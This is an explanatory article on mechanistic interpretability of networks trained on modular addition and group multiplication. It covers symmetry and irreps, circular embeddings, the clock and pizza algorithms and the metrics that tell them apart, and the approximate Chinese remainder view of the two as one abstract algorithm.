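# Does the symmetry of a task determine what a neural network learns? Representation geometry and algorithms

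## What symmetry, representation geometry and algorithm mean here

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its activations, and passes that list through layers of adjustable weights to produce an answer. A list of numbers is also a point in a space, so a set of inputs forms a shape inside the network, which researchers can examine. When the task has a symmetry, this shape is often regular. For instance, networks trained to add numbers the way a clock adds hours tend to place the numbers on circles. But symmetry may not fully determine what a network learns, because it could fix the shape in which the network stores its inputs and still leave open what the network computes from that shape. Researchers who have analyzed very similar small networks disagree about how much it leaves open.

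### Groups, actions and irreps

Mathematicians describe symmetry with groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to give an element of the set. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The hours of a clock form a group under addition mod 12, which keeps only the remainder after division by 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. The identity is 0, and the inverse of 3 is 9. This is the cyclic group C₁₂, and there is a cyclic group Cₙ for every positive whole number n. The reorderings of three objects form another group, S₃, with six elements. Order matters in S₃, because swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives a different arrangement from making the same swaps in the opposite order.

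A group acts on a set when each group element moves the members of the set around, and combining two elements has the same effect as making their moves one after the other. In C₁₂, the element 3 moves every hour on the dial forward three places. A function is invariant under an action if moving the input doesn't change the output, and equivariant if moving the input moves the output correspondingly. The largest of three numbers is invariant under S₃, since shuffling the numbers doesn't change it. Addition mod 12 can be invariant or equivariant, depending on the action. Adding 3 to the first number and subtracting 3 from the second doesn't change the sum, while adding 3 to the first number alone moves the sum forward by 3.

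In mathematics, a representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying two matrices matches combining the two elements. (Machine-learning researchers use the same word for whatever a network stores about its inputs.) An irrep, or irreducible representation, is one that does not split into smaller blocks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) lists the irreps of cyclic groups over the real numbers. One irrep sends every element to 1. If n is even, another sends even numbers to 1 and odd numbers to −1. All the others are rotations of the plane that send the number x to a turn of 2πkx/n, where the frequency k is a whole number between 0 and n/2. On the dial, frequency 1 turns 30° per hour. Frequency 5 turns 150° per hour and visits the same twelve points in a different order. Frequency 2 turns 60° per hour, so 1 and 7 land on the same point.

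The 3 × 3 matrices of zeros and ones that permute three coordinates form a representation of S₃. It is reducible because every permutation leaves the vector (1, 1, 1) fixed. The three coordinate axes project onto the plane perpendicular to this vector in directions 120° apart, pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The six permutations act on this plane as the six rotations and reflections of the triangle, which gives the standard irrep of S₃. The group also has the trivial irrep and a sign irrep, which gives 1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number.

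It matters whether the symmetry belongs to the task, the data or the architecture. A task is symmetric when its correct answers respect the group, as sums mod 12 do. The statistics of data can be symmetric even when no task is specified. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that how often the names of two months occur near each other in text depends, to a good approximation, only on the interval between them, and attributes the circles that language models form for months to this symmetry. An architecture is symmetric when its wiring makes it equivariant whatever its weights are. For example, a convolutional layer slides one filter across an image, so its output shifts when the image shifts.

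The small networks in dispute have no such guarantee for the group they learn. They receive each number as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1, in which 4 is no nearer to 5 than to 90. A first layer, the embedding, then gives each number a learned vector. Scrambling the names of the numbers, in both inputs and answers, would leave the problem equally hard for the network, so any circle in the embeddings has to come from the table of sums. Yet Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024) that networks trained to multiply group elements become approximately equivariant in both inputs. The symmetry is not quite exact in the training data either, because experimenters usually train on a random part of the table, which does not map onto itself when the numbers shift.

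### Why symmetry favours waves

Suppose the similarity between two numbers on a cycle depends only on how far apart they are. Then the matrix of similarities is circulant, which means that each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Here is the matrix for the numbers mod 4 when each number has similarity 2 with itself, 1 with its neighbours and 0 with its opposite.

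| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **3** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Eigenvectors provide a standard way to turn a matrix of similarities into positions. Scaling each eigenvector to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives one coordinate for every point. The dot product of two points (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) then equals their similarity.

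The eigenvectors here are easy to find by trial. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 4 in every row, so the eigenvalue is 4. Multiplying it by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 2, 0, −2, 0, so the eigenvalue is 2, and (0, 1, 0, −1) also has eigenvalue 2. The alternating list (1, −1, 1, −1) gives 0 in every row, so its eigenvalue is 0 and it adds no coordinate. After scaling, the first list adds the same coordinate, 1, to every point. The two lists with eigenvalue 2 put the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which are four evenly spaced points on a circle, in order. The dot products of the points also match the original similarities. For example, with all three coordinates, 0 is at (1, 1, 0) and 1 is at (1, 0, 1), and their dot product is 1.

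Those two lists are a cosine and a sine, sampled every quarter turn, and the same thing happens for any n. Let c(d) be the similarity of two numbers d steps apart. Applying the matrix to the wave cos(2πkx/n) gives, at position x, the sum over all d of c(d) cos(2πk(x + d)/n). The addition formula splits each term into a product of cosines minus a product of sines. The sine products for d and −d cancel, because similarity is the same in both directions. What remains is the original wave times a constant,

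λₖ = Σ c(d) cos(2πkd/n), summed over d.

The sine wave of the same frequency has the same constant. Two waves a quarter cycle apart trace a circle if their amplitudes are equal, and an ellipse otherwise. Moving every number one step along the cycle rotates the circle by 2πk/n, so these circles are the rotation irreps again, with each number now represented as a point on the circle.

The symmetry fixes the waves but not the sizes λₖ. If neighbours instead have similarity 0 and opposites have similarity 1, the matrix is still circulant and has the same eigenvectors, but the alternating list now has eigenvalue 3 and the circle only 1. The most prominent feature of the arrangement is then a split between even and odd numbers. If every pair of different numbers is equally similar, every frequency has the same eigenvalue, and the points are equally far apart in n − 1 dimensions. The theory of neural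 collapse predicts this last arrangement for trained classifiers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) contrasts it with networks trained on modular addition, where a two-dimensional circle consistently appears across many studies. Both arrangements respect the symmetry of the cycle, so something else has to explain why a network learns one rather than the other.

Another gap in the argument is that it starts from a table of similarities. Simple word-embedding models learn from such a table, and Karkada and colleagues can prove that circles result in those models. A network trained on sums never receives one, so the argument gives good reason to expect waves there but does not prove them. The expectation mostly holds, but *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also reports networks whose embeddings for modular addition formed lines or looping curves with different frequencies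 along different axes.

### Four levels of description

Two networks can be alike at one level of description and differ at another. The input-output function is the mapping from each input to its answer. Representation geometry is the shape that the inputs form in activation space, described by distances and angles. An algorithm is the sequence of intermediate quantities that a network computes, together with how it computes each from the last. The lowest level is the weights, and a circuit is the set of weights and neurons that carries out all or part of an algorithm. Weights alone are a poor basis for comparing networks, because reordering the neurons of a layer, along with their connections, moves many weights but leaves the function, geometry and algorithm unchanged.

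Two algorithms can use the same representation and ordinarily give the same answers, yet differ in ways that can be tested. Suppose two clerks look up numbers in a printed telephone directory with a million entries in alphabetical order. One reads from the first page until the name turns up. The other opens the book in the middle, rules out the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats this with the remaining half. Both find the same numbers, but the first reads about half a million entries on average and the second about twenty. If the printer puts one entry out of place, the first clerk still finds it, but the second will usually miss it. Much of the experimental work on small networks uses disturbances of this kind, such as deleting part of a network's activations and checking which answers fail.

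It is not obvious how finely to describe an algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, give the example of breadth-first search, which explores a web of linked points by visiting all neighbours of the starting point, then all neighbours of those. One programmer may implement it with a linked list and another with a queue. The machine code can look very different, but McCracken and colleagues count both programs as implementations of one abstract algorithm. By a loose enough standard, the two clerks also share an algorithm, since both eliminate entries until the right one remains. Most people would find that description too coarse to be useful, but it is hard to say exactly where a description becomes too coarse.

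### The standard experiment

Most of the work follows the setup in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). A network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give their sum mod 113. The network is a one-layer transformer, a single-block version of the architecture behind language models. Each number gets an embedding of 128 coordinates. Four attention heads combine the two embeddings, weighting the information from each input position, and a hidden layer of 512 neurons processes the result. The neurons apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The network then produces 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer, and gives the answer with the highest score.

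Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest. They used weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the data. This late jump is the "grokking" of the title. When they broke the embeddings down into waves, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any noticeable size, and later layers made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The numbers therefore lay on several circles. One circle might not be enough because a score that follows a single wave barely distinguishes the right answer from its neighbours on the circle. With 113 points, a wrong answer one step away scores 99.8% of the peak. Using several frequencies helps because their waves agree at the right answer and largely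 disagree elsewhere.

Other groups vary the ingredients. Zhong and colleagues worked mod 59 and compared ordinary attention with a version that always weights both inputs equally. Chughtai and colleagues trained on the multiplication tables of several groups, including S₅, the 120 permutations of five objects; their main experiment used a simpler network with no attention, and they trained one-layer transformers on the same groups for comparison. Wu and colleagues write the network without attention in one line. For inputs x and y, the score of a candidate answer z is

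score(z) = bias(z) + Σ uᵢ(z) · ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)), summed over the hidden neurons i,

where l, r and u are tables of learned numbers. The two inputs meet only in a sum inside the ReLU. Whatever such a network does that resembles multiplying them, it has to assemble from that sum and a function that cuts off negative values, whereas attention gives a transformer a more direct way to multiply.

All this work rests on the universality hypothesis, the idea that different networks trained on the same task learn the same things. If it is true, researchers can learn something about the other networks by analyzing one. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis from a weak one. Under strong universality, every network trained in a similar way learns the same features and circuits. Weak universality requires only that the networks share an algorithm and a family of features,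 and each network may use a different, somewhat arbitrary selection from that family. Two networks that add mod 113 with different sets of five frequencies would violate the strong form but satisfy the weak one.

The violation would be mild, however, because the task doesn't favor one frequency over another, such as 14 over 15. Multiplying every number by 3, inputs and answers alike, keeps all the sums mod 113 correct but turns a circle of one frequency into a circle of another. Because 113 is prime, some multiplication turns any frequency into any other, and McCracken and colleagues use this method to compare neurons of different frequencies. Permutation groups are a more demanding test because their irreps differ in dimension, and no relabelling can exchange a small one for a large one.

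Researchers hold three main views on what follows from the shared shapes. Zhong and colleagues hold that networks with the same circular embeddings can run different algorithms: a "clock" that multiplies the embeddings to add their angles, and a "pizza" that averages them. McCracken and colleagues answer that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports that clock networks form the same disc in their intermediate activations as pizza networks do. The third view, from work on group multiplication, is that symmetry supplies the irreps as features but does not determine how a network combines them. Wu and colleagues recount that two earlier teams studied the same model and task but reached different conclusions about the algorithm.

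## The view that one symmetric task admits different algorithms: clock and pizza

Nanda and colleagues found the clock algorithm in their transformer for addition mod 113. Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm in a similar network with constant attention, which always weights both inputs equally. Both algorithms follow from a few lines of trigonometry, so we can say exactly where they differ.

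### The clock multiplies

Suppose a network places each number a on a circle of frequency k, at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and p is the modulus. The clock multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs a and b and combines the products:

cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb = cos(w(a + b))

sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb = sin(w(a + b))

These are the coordinates of the sum's own point on the circle. The network then scores each candidate answer c by the dot product of this point with (cos wc, sin wc), which works out as

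clock score = cos(w(a + b − c)).

The right answer scores 1 for every a and b. On a twelve-hour dial with 0 at (1, 0) and each hour 30° further round, 8 is at (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 is at (−1, 0). The clock algorithm combines products of these coordinates to get (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°, which is 2 o'clock. Candidate 2 scores 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87.

The scoring step needs only fixed weights, but the multiplication is harder because a layer of weights can only add up its inputs. An attention head can multiply because it scales the information from each position by a weight that depends on the inputs. In the network mod 113, one head's attention weights rose and fell with the inputs at frequency 35, and the hidden layer did the rest of the multiplication.

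Nanda and colleagues found the products in the hidden layer. The weights from its neurons to the scores (logits) lie almost entirely along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the weights' overall size. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14, the neurons' activity was mostly 44.6 cos wa cos wb − 43.6 sin wa sin wb. The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. When they removed everything except the waves in a + b from the well-understood neurons, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell by 77%. When they deleted the ten directions instead, the network did worse than a uniform guess. A weighted sum of clock scores over the five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

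### The pizza averages

The pizza starts from the same two points but takes their average, which standard identities turn into

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The second factor is a direction at half the angle of the sum. The first factor depends only on the difference between the inputs and sets how far the average lies from the centre. When the first factor is negative, the average lies on the opposite side of the centre. For instance, 8 and 6 average to a point at 210°, and 1 and 1 to a point at 30°, although both pairs sum to 2. All pairs with a given sum average to points on one line through the centre. The points closest to that line fill two opposite slices of the disc, which give the pizza algorithm its name.

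Doubling the angle removes the ambiguity, since 210° and 30° both double to 60°. If the network doubles the angle and keeps the length, the scores become

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This method requires absolute values, but it doesn't require multiplying one input by the other. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The simplest version that Zhong and colleagues describe relies on |cos t| − |sin t| staying within about 0.17 of cos 2t. For 8 and 6, the average is (−0.75, −0.43), so the difference of absolute values is 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.61. The point (0.32, 0.61) lies at about 63°, which is closest to 2 o'clock.

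With exact doubling, the factor for 8 and 6 is cos 30°, or 0.87, so the right answer scores 0.87 and its neighbours score 0.75. The candidates rank in the same order as for the clock, but the right answer leads by less. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the dial, so their average is the centre, the factor is cos 90° = 0, and every candidate scores 0. The pairs 2 and 8, and 3 and 9, also average to the centre although their sums differ, so the network cannot recover the answer from this average.

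Adding more circles of the same kind does not fix the failure for these pairs on a twelve-hour dial. Numbers six hours apart are opposite on every circle of odd frequency. A circle of even frequency puts each hour on the same point as the hour six later, so it cannot separate 8 from 2 as an answer. With a prime modulus such as 7, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and using several frequencies does fix the failure. For the inputs 0 and 3, the factors at frequencies 1, 2 and 3 are 0.22, 0.90 and 0.62. The candidates then score as follows, with totals calculated before rounding.

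| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.75 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −0.56 | −0.62 |
| 1 or 5 | −0.05 | −0.81 | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| 0 or 6 | −0.20 | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.22 |

The right answer leads by 0.08 with frequency 1 alone, a margin that a little noise elsewhere in the network could erase, and by 1.52 with all three frequencies. Using all three works equally well for every pair of different numbers mod 7, because any other nonzero difference produces the same three factors in some order.

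A network that first adds its embeddings can hardly avoid a factor of this kind. Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y that treats x and y alike has the form cos((x − y)/2) · g(x + y). A ReLU does not remove the factor, at least when the neuron's bias is negligible, because shrinking its input shrinks its output in proportion. Zhong and colleagues therefore define the pizza algorithm by this factor in the scores rather than by any particular wiring.

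### How a ReLU layer doubles an angle

Trained networks double the angle with many more neurons than the simplest version needs. In one small network without attention, Zhong and colleagues traced the largest circle to 44 neurons. When they fed in points from all around the circle, the neurons' combined output closely followed 8 cos(2t + 2), where t is the input angle. The neurons therefore double the angle, but a list of 44 weights does not explain why.

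In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer with constant attention trained on addition mod 59. They found that, for the neurons at each main frequency, the angle in a neuron's output weights was almost exactly twice the angle in its input weights. Let t = w(a + b)/2 be the direction of the average, and let φ be the angle in a neuron's input weights, which is its preferred direction. The neuron's input is proportional to cos(t − φ) times the length of the average, and the ReLU passes this input only when the average lies within 90° of φ. The neuron then adds to the score of candidate c in proportion to cos(wc − 2φ).

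If the preferred directions are spread evenly round the circle, the sum over neurons approximates an integral over a full turn:

∫ ReLU(cos(t − φ)) · cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)).

To check this, we can write φ = t + θ. The ReLU is then cos θ for θ between −90° and 90°, and zero elsewhere. The other term splits into cos(wc − 2t) cos 2θ + sin(wc − 2t) sin 2θ. The sine part cancels between θ and −θ, leaving cos(wc − 2t) times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −90° to 90°. That integral is ⅔, and 2t is w(a + b). If the average lies on the other side of the centre, t changes by 180° and 2t by a full turn, so the result is the same.

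A real layer has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral with a sum, in which each neuron acts like one rectangle under a curve. The neuron's activation and output angle set the rectangle's height, and the size of its weights sets the width. In the main network of Yip and colleagues, which used four frequencies, the sum differed from the true integral by 3% to 5%.

They also derived limits on this error from the weights alone, without running the network. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so a rectangle of known width can only be wrong by a limited amount. Adding up these amounts takes time proportional to the number of neurons, and the resulting limit holds for all 3,481 pairs of inputs. The limits came to between 48% and 70% of the integral, far looser than the actual error, which Yip and colleagues attribute to their incomplete understanding of how the rectangles are spaced.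 But any limit below 100% rules out a worthless approximation. Earlier work had established what the layer does only by running it on every input, which shows that the output is right but gives no shorter explanation of why. The limits cover the main absolute-value part of the calculation and leave out some smaller terms, so they don't prove that the whole network adds correctly.

The pattern is common but not universal. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starts. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Those networks had 358 circles in total. For 82% of the circles, the measured errors were all below 0.1. Replacing the integral with zero would give an error of 0.85.

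### Telling the two apart in trained networks

In their main comparison, Zhong and colleagues train two transformers on addition mod 59, one with standard attention and one with constant attention. Both reach 100% accuracy and place the numbers on almost perfect circles.

The first test measures whether the network treats the two embeddings interchangeably. For a given pair of inputs and a candidate answer, the gradient is how much the answer's score changes with each coordinate of an embedding. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between the gradients for the first and second input, averaged over a random sample of cases. It is 100% for a network that uses only the sum of the embeddings, because the two gradients are identical. For the clock, differentiating the score gives a similarity of cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% for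 the constant-attention network and 33.36% for the standard one.

The gap is large, but the first figure, near 100%, is weak evidence of what training did, because constant attention adds the two embeddings almost by construction. The second figure is low enough to rule out a pure pizza algorithm, but it isn't zero, so the standard network does not follow the clock formula exactly.

Distance irrelevance tests the factor in a − b more directly. It is the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among input pairs with the same a − b, averaged over all values of a − b and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. The result is 0 if the difference between the inputs fully determines the logit, and close to 1 if the difference is irrelevant. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one. Zhong and colleagues treat this as the deciding measure when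 the two measures disagree. Their dividing line is a convention, though. They describe pizzas as typically falling between 0 and 0.4, but use 0.6 as the threshold when they map the boundary between the two algorithms.

They also tested the networks by removing circles. If a network runs a pizza on each circle, then a single circle should fail for inputs that lie nearly opposite each other on it. With only its largest circle, the constant-attention network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. The accuracy of the standard network did not depend on a − b. Its six largest principal components, which make up three circles, were enough for 100% accuracy, while the constant-attention network reached 91.4% with its own six largest. (Zhong and colleagues also report 99.7% for its three main circles, perhaps because the six largest components are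 not exactly those circles.)

The three main circles of the constant-attention network have frequencies 17, 3 and 15, and the formula shows how a small factor on one circle can be offset by larger factors on the others. Two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite on the frequency-17 circle, so the factor there is only 0.03, but it is 0.53 for frequency 3 and 0.34 for frequency 15.

Isolating one circle also let Zhong and colleagues compare the logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of their variance on each of the three circles, and the clock formula about 75%. The two formulas share the term cos(w(a + b − c)), and Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, calculate that each explains 81% of the variance in scores generated from the other. An exact pizza would therefore give the clock formula a result similar to the observed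 75%, so that figure is not a sign that the network is partly a clock. The pizza formula's 99% is better evidence of which algorithm the network uses, because an exact clock would have given that formula only 81%.

Whole networks are harder to classify than isolated circles. Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the full logits of their constant-attention network, which should have been a pizza, and the clock formula won, explaining 98% of the variance against 86%. They traced the result by splitting the ReLU into two halves, |x|/2 and x/2. The absolute-value half on its own matched the pizza, at 99% against 85%. The other half added a correction. Most neurons respond to a weaker second wave at twice their main frequency, and this contributes scores proportional to

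−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

For inputs opposite each other on the main circle, w(a − b) is 180° and the first part equals 1, so the correction is largest where the pizza's factor is 0. If the correction were, for example, half as strong as the main term, the combined factor would vary between 0.5 and 0.75 as the difference between the inputs changes, while the pizza's factor alone would vary between 0 and 1. A network can average its embeddings, double the angle and still produce scores much like a clock's. So the 95% fit that Nanda and colleagues reported is not enough on its own to identify a clock, although they had other evidence for the multiplication.

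Zhong and colleagues had found the same correction in their own network, as "accompanying pizzas", extra circles at twice the frequency of the main ones. By the end of training these circles hardly mattered, since accuracy without them was still 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the extra circles help early in training and that weight decay later prunes them. Weight decay could explain why the two teams' networks differ, since Zhong and colleagues set it to 2 and Yip and colleagues to 0.01, but neither team tested this.

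### From pizza to clock

If both algorithms solve the task, something else must determine which one a network learns. Zhong and colleagues looked for this factor by blending their two architectures. They replaced each matrix of attention weights M with αM + (1 − α)J, where J is a matrix of ones. The attention rate α runs from 0 for constant attention to 1 for standard attention. They then trained many networks with randomly chosen rates and kept those that reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs.

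With 128 coordinates per embedding, networks with circular embeddings tended to use the pizza algorithm at low attention rates and the clock algorithm at high ones. Zhong and colleagues call this a phase transition because the internal computation changes over a fairly narrow range of attention rates while accuracy stays perfect. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, and they suspect that networks near it use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

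When they varied the width between 32 and 512, the boundary moved to higher attention rates in wider networks. They propose that a wider network gains more capacity in its linear layers than in its attention, because each attention weight remains a single number however long the embeddings are. If so, a wide enough network should learn the pizza algorithm even with standard attention. After several attempts at a width of 1,024, they obtained a network with distance irrelevance 0.156 and gradient symmetricity 99.5%. This is the most informative network in the study because it learned to add the embeddings even though nothing in its architecture forced it to. However, it is only one network, and they do not say how many attempts failed.

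The change from pizza to clock also appeared when a smoother activation function replaced ReLU, when the first and second inputs had separate embeddings, and when an equals sign was added to the input. It can also happen within a single training run. A network with standard attention showed a pizza-like pattern early in training that gradually faded.

Networks without attention do not always learn the pizza. Zhong and colleagues trained several, and the one that places the two embeddings side by side before its single hidden layer generally had very high distance irrelevance and was less likely to form circles than those that add the embeddings. Sager and colleagues later found something similar mod 31, in networks with two hidden layers that also receive their inputs side by side. They varied the learning rule, the method that turns errors into weight changes, and distance irrelevance stayed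 above 0.97 under every rule that led to generalization. Adding the pizza's terms to a clock fit barely improved it, whereas the same terms would have explained another 19% of the variance for an artificial pizza. The learning rule changed how many neurons took part in the computation, but it never produced a pizza. In these experiments, how the two inputs were first combined mattered more than how the network was optimized.

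### Solutions without circles

The comparison of clocks and pizzas covers only a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. By their criterion, 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings, compared with 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers. They did not work out how the other networks, such as those with lines and looping curves, perform the addition.

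The criterion is strict, so the shares probably understate how often networks use waves. It takes the four largest principal components of the embeddings, measures how much of each a single frequency accounts for, and requires an average of at least 99.5%. Principal components are ordered by size, so they can mix two circles that are almost equally large. Each component then contains two frequencies, and the network fails the test even though its embeddings consist only of circles. Still, such mixing would not obviously produce a line, and some of these networks may well run algorithms that nobody has described.

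### What follows if the metrics are right

If the metrics are valid, two networks can learn the same task perfectly and store the numbers on the same kind of circle, yet differ in how their scores depend on a − b. This difference also matters in practice, because removing all but one circle makes only one of the networks fail on nearly opposite inputs.

The symmetry of the task permits both algorithms. Shifting a by one amount and b by another shifts the correct sum by the total. The clock's scores follow every such pair of shifts exactly. The pizza's scores do so only when both inputs shift by the same amount, because any other pair of shifts changes a − b and therefore the factor in front. Its highest score still stays on the right answer, as long as the frequencies together give that answer a large enough lead. Training rewards correct answers with a comfortable lead, which a network can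 produce without scores that respect the full symmetry of the task.

It is unclear whether the clock and the pizza are two different algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* reports the pizza's disc of averages in clock networks, including the one that Zhong and colleagues released.

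## The view that clock and pizza networks share one algorithm

Two papers by overlapping teams argue that the clock and the pizza are one algorithm. McCracken and colleagues accept that the two circuits compute their features differently, but argue that both carry out the same abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues make the stronger claim that the networks' intermediate representations also have the same shape, and that the clock's circle does not arise in training. Both papers rely on the same description of single neurons.

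### Neurons that add two waves

A neuron's preactivation is its input before the ReLU. McCracken and colleagues propose that almost every neuron in the first hidden layer is a "simple neuron", whose preactivation adds a wave in a to a wave in b of the same frequency:

N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), with w = 2πk/p as before.

The phases φ and ψ determine which values of a and b excite the neuron most. Its weights to the scores form a third wave, cos(wc + φ + ψ), so it adds most to the score of the answer that is the sum of those two values. A neuron in a pure clock would instead receive cos(w(a + b) + φ), which cannot be written as a wave in a plus a wave in b.

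To test the proposal, McCracken and colleagues replaced the first-layer neurons of trained networks with fitted simple neurons. Accuracy stayed at 100% over much of a large grid of learning rates and weight decays, with ten random starts for each setting. In networks without attention, sums of the waves that make up simple neurons could replace the neurons in every layer. In deeper transformers, the replacements for neurons after the first layer also needed waves in a + b. About a quarter of the attention-free networks they trained mod 91 had some first-layer neurons that were not simple. These "fine-tuning" neurons mix several related frequencies, and deleting them barely affected accuracy in the network they examined.

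This proposal casts doubt on part of the evidence for the clock. Nanda and colleagues found products of the two inputs' waves in the hidden layer's output, after the ReLU. Applying a ReLU to a sum of waves also creates such products, so finding them there does not show that attention had already multiplied the inputs.

McCracken and colleagues also offer an explanation for the lines and looping curves that Zhong and colleagues saw in some embeddings. They show that in a network trained mod 91, two principal components form a circle when they share a frequency and a looping curve when they don't. This accounts for those shapes, but not for all the networks that failed the test for circular embeddings, because that test checks each component's frequencies separately.

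### Approximate cosets

The Chinese remainder theorem concerns exact remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on up to 87, and the second allows 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88. Only 10 is on both lists. The theorem guarantees a single answer because 7 and 13 have no common factor and multiply to 91. Each list is a coset, here meaning all the numbers with a given remainder. A wave of frequency 13 repeats every 7 numbers mod 91, so a neuron with that frequency responds equally to every member of a coset like the first list.

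A prime modulus has no such repeats, so McCracken and colleagues loosen the definition. For frequency k, let d be the number for which kd = 1 mod p. Then x and x + d are next to each other on the frequency-k circle, however far apart they are as numbers. An approximate coset around c is a run of neighbours on this circle:

{c − id, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + jd}.

For example, take 4 + 7 = 11 mod 13, with frequencies 1 and 5. At frequency 1, the answers within two places of 11 are 9, 10, 11, 12 and 0. At frequency 5, d is 8, because 5 × 8 = 40 = 1 mod 13. Stepping by 8 in both directions from 11 gives 8, 3, 11, 6 and 1. Only 11 belongs to both sets.

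A network adds graded scores instead of intersecting sets, but the effect is similar. If each frequency contributes a cosine that peaks at the right answer, 11, then frequency 1 alone gives 11 a score of 1 and its neighbours 10 and 12 a score of 0.89. With both frequencies, 11 scores 2 and the next-highest score is 0.69, shared by 8, 9, 0 and 1.

The approximate Chinese remainder algorithm generalizes this example. The network uses a few frequencies, and for each one it has neurons whose phases single out different approximate cosets containing the answer. It adds the neurons' contributions to each possible answer's score and outputs the answer with the highest total.

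The analogy with the Chinese remainder theorem is imperfect. In the theorem, a single remainder leaves many candidates, so both remainders are needed to find the answer. In a network trained with a prime modulus, each frequency on its own gives the right answer the highest score, and adding frequencies only increases the margin. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that a network can solve the task with one frequency, although they rarely see this happen.

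Their definition of an approximate coset is also very broad. A run of neighbours of any length qualifies, even one that includes every number. They prove that simple neurons activate only on approximate cosets, but they note that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem. The theorem therefore adds little to the finding that the neurons compute waves, which Nanda and Zhong and their colleagues would also accept.

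The evidence is mixed on whether networks prefer exact cosets where they exist. With a modulus of 66, which has the factors 2, 3 and 11, every architecture tended to choose frequencies that give exact cosets. With a modulus of 91, McCracken and colleagues trained attention-free networks from 100,000 random starts and found each frequency about equally often. They say this second result led them to the idea of approximate cosets.

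### Why a few frequencies are enough

McCracken and colleagues claim that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They model the score of candidate c as a sum of cosines,

h(c) = Σ cos(2πkᵢ(c − a − b)/p), summed over m randomly chosen frequencies kᵢ.

The right answer scores m. A wrong answer comes close only if it lies near the peak of almost every wave at once. The chance of this coincidence shrinks exponentially as m grows, while the number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to p. A number of frequencies proportional to log p is therefore enough to keep all the wrong answers down. More precisely, the right answer leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

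m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.16, this simplifies to m > ln p. For p = 113, that means at least five frequencies, the number Nanda and colleagues found in their network. The match is not strong evidence, because other choices of ρ and δ give other numbers. The proof is also heuristic, because it replaces each cosine with the parabola that fits its peak, which is a poor approximation away from the peak.

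The experimental support is better. McCracken and colleagues trained attention-free networks with moduli up to 4,999 and transformers with moduli up to 4,013, and found that a logarithmic curve closely fit the number of frequencies. According to *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, the constants are nearly identical for clock and pizza architectures.

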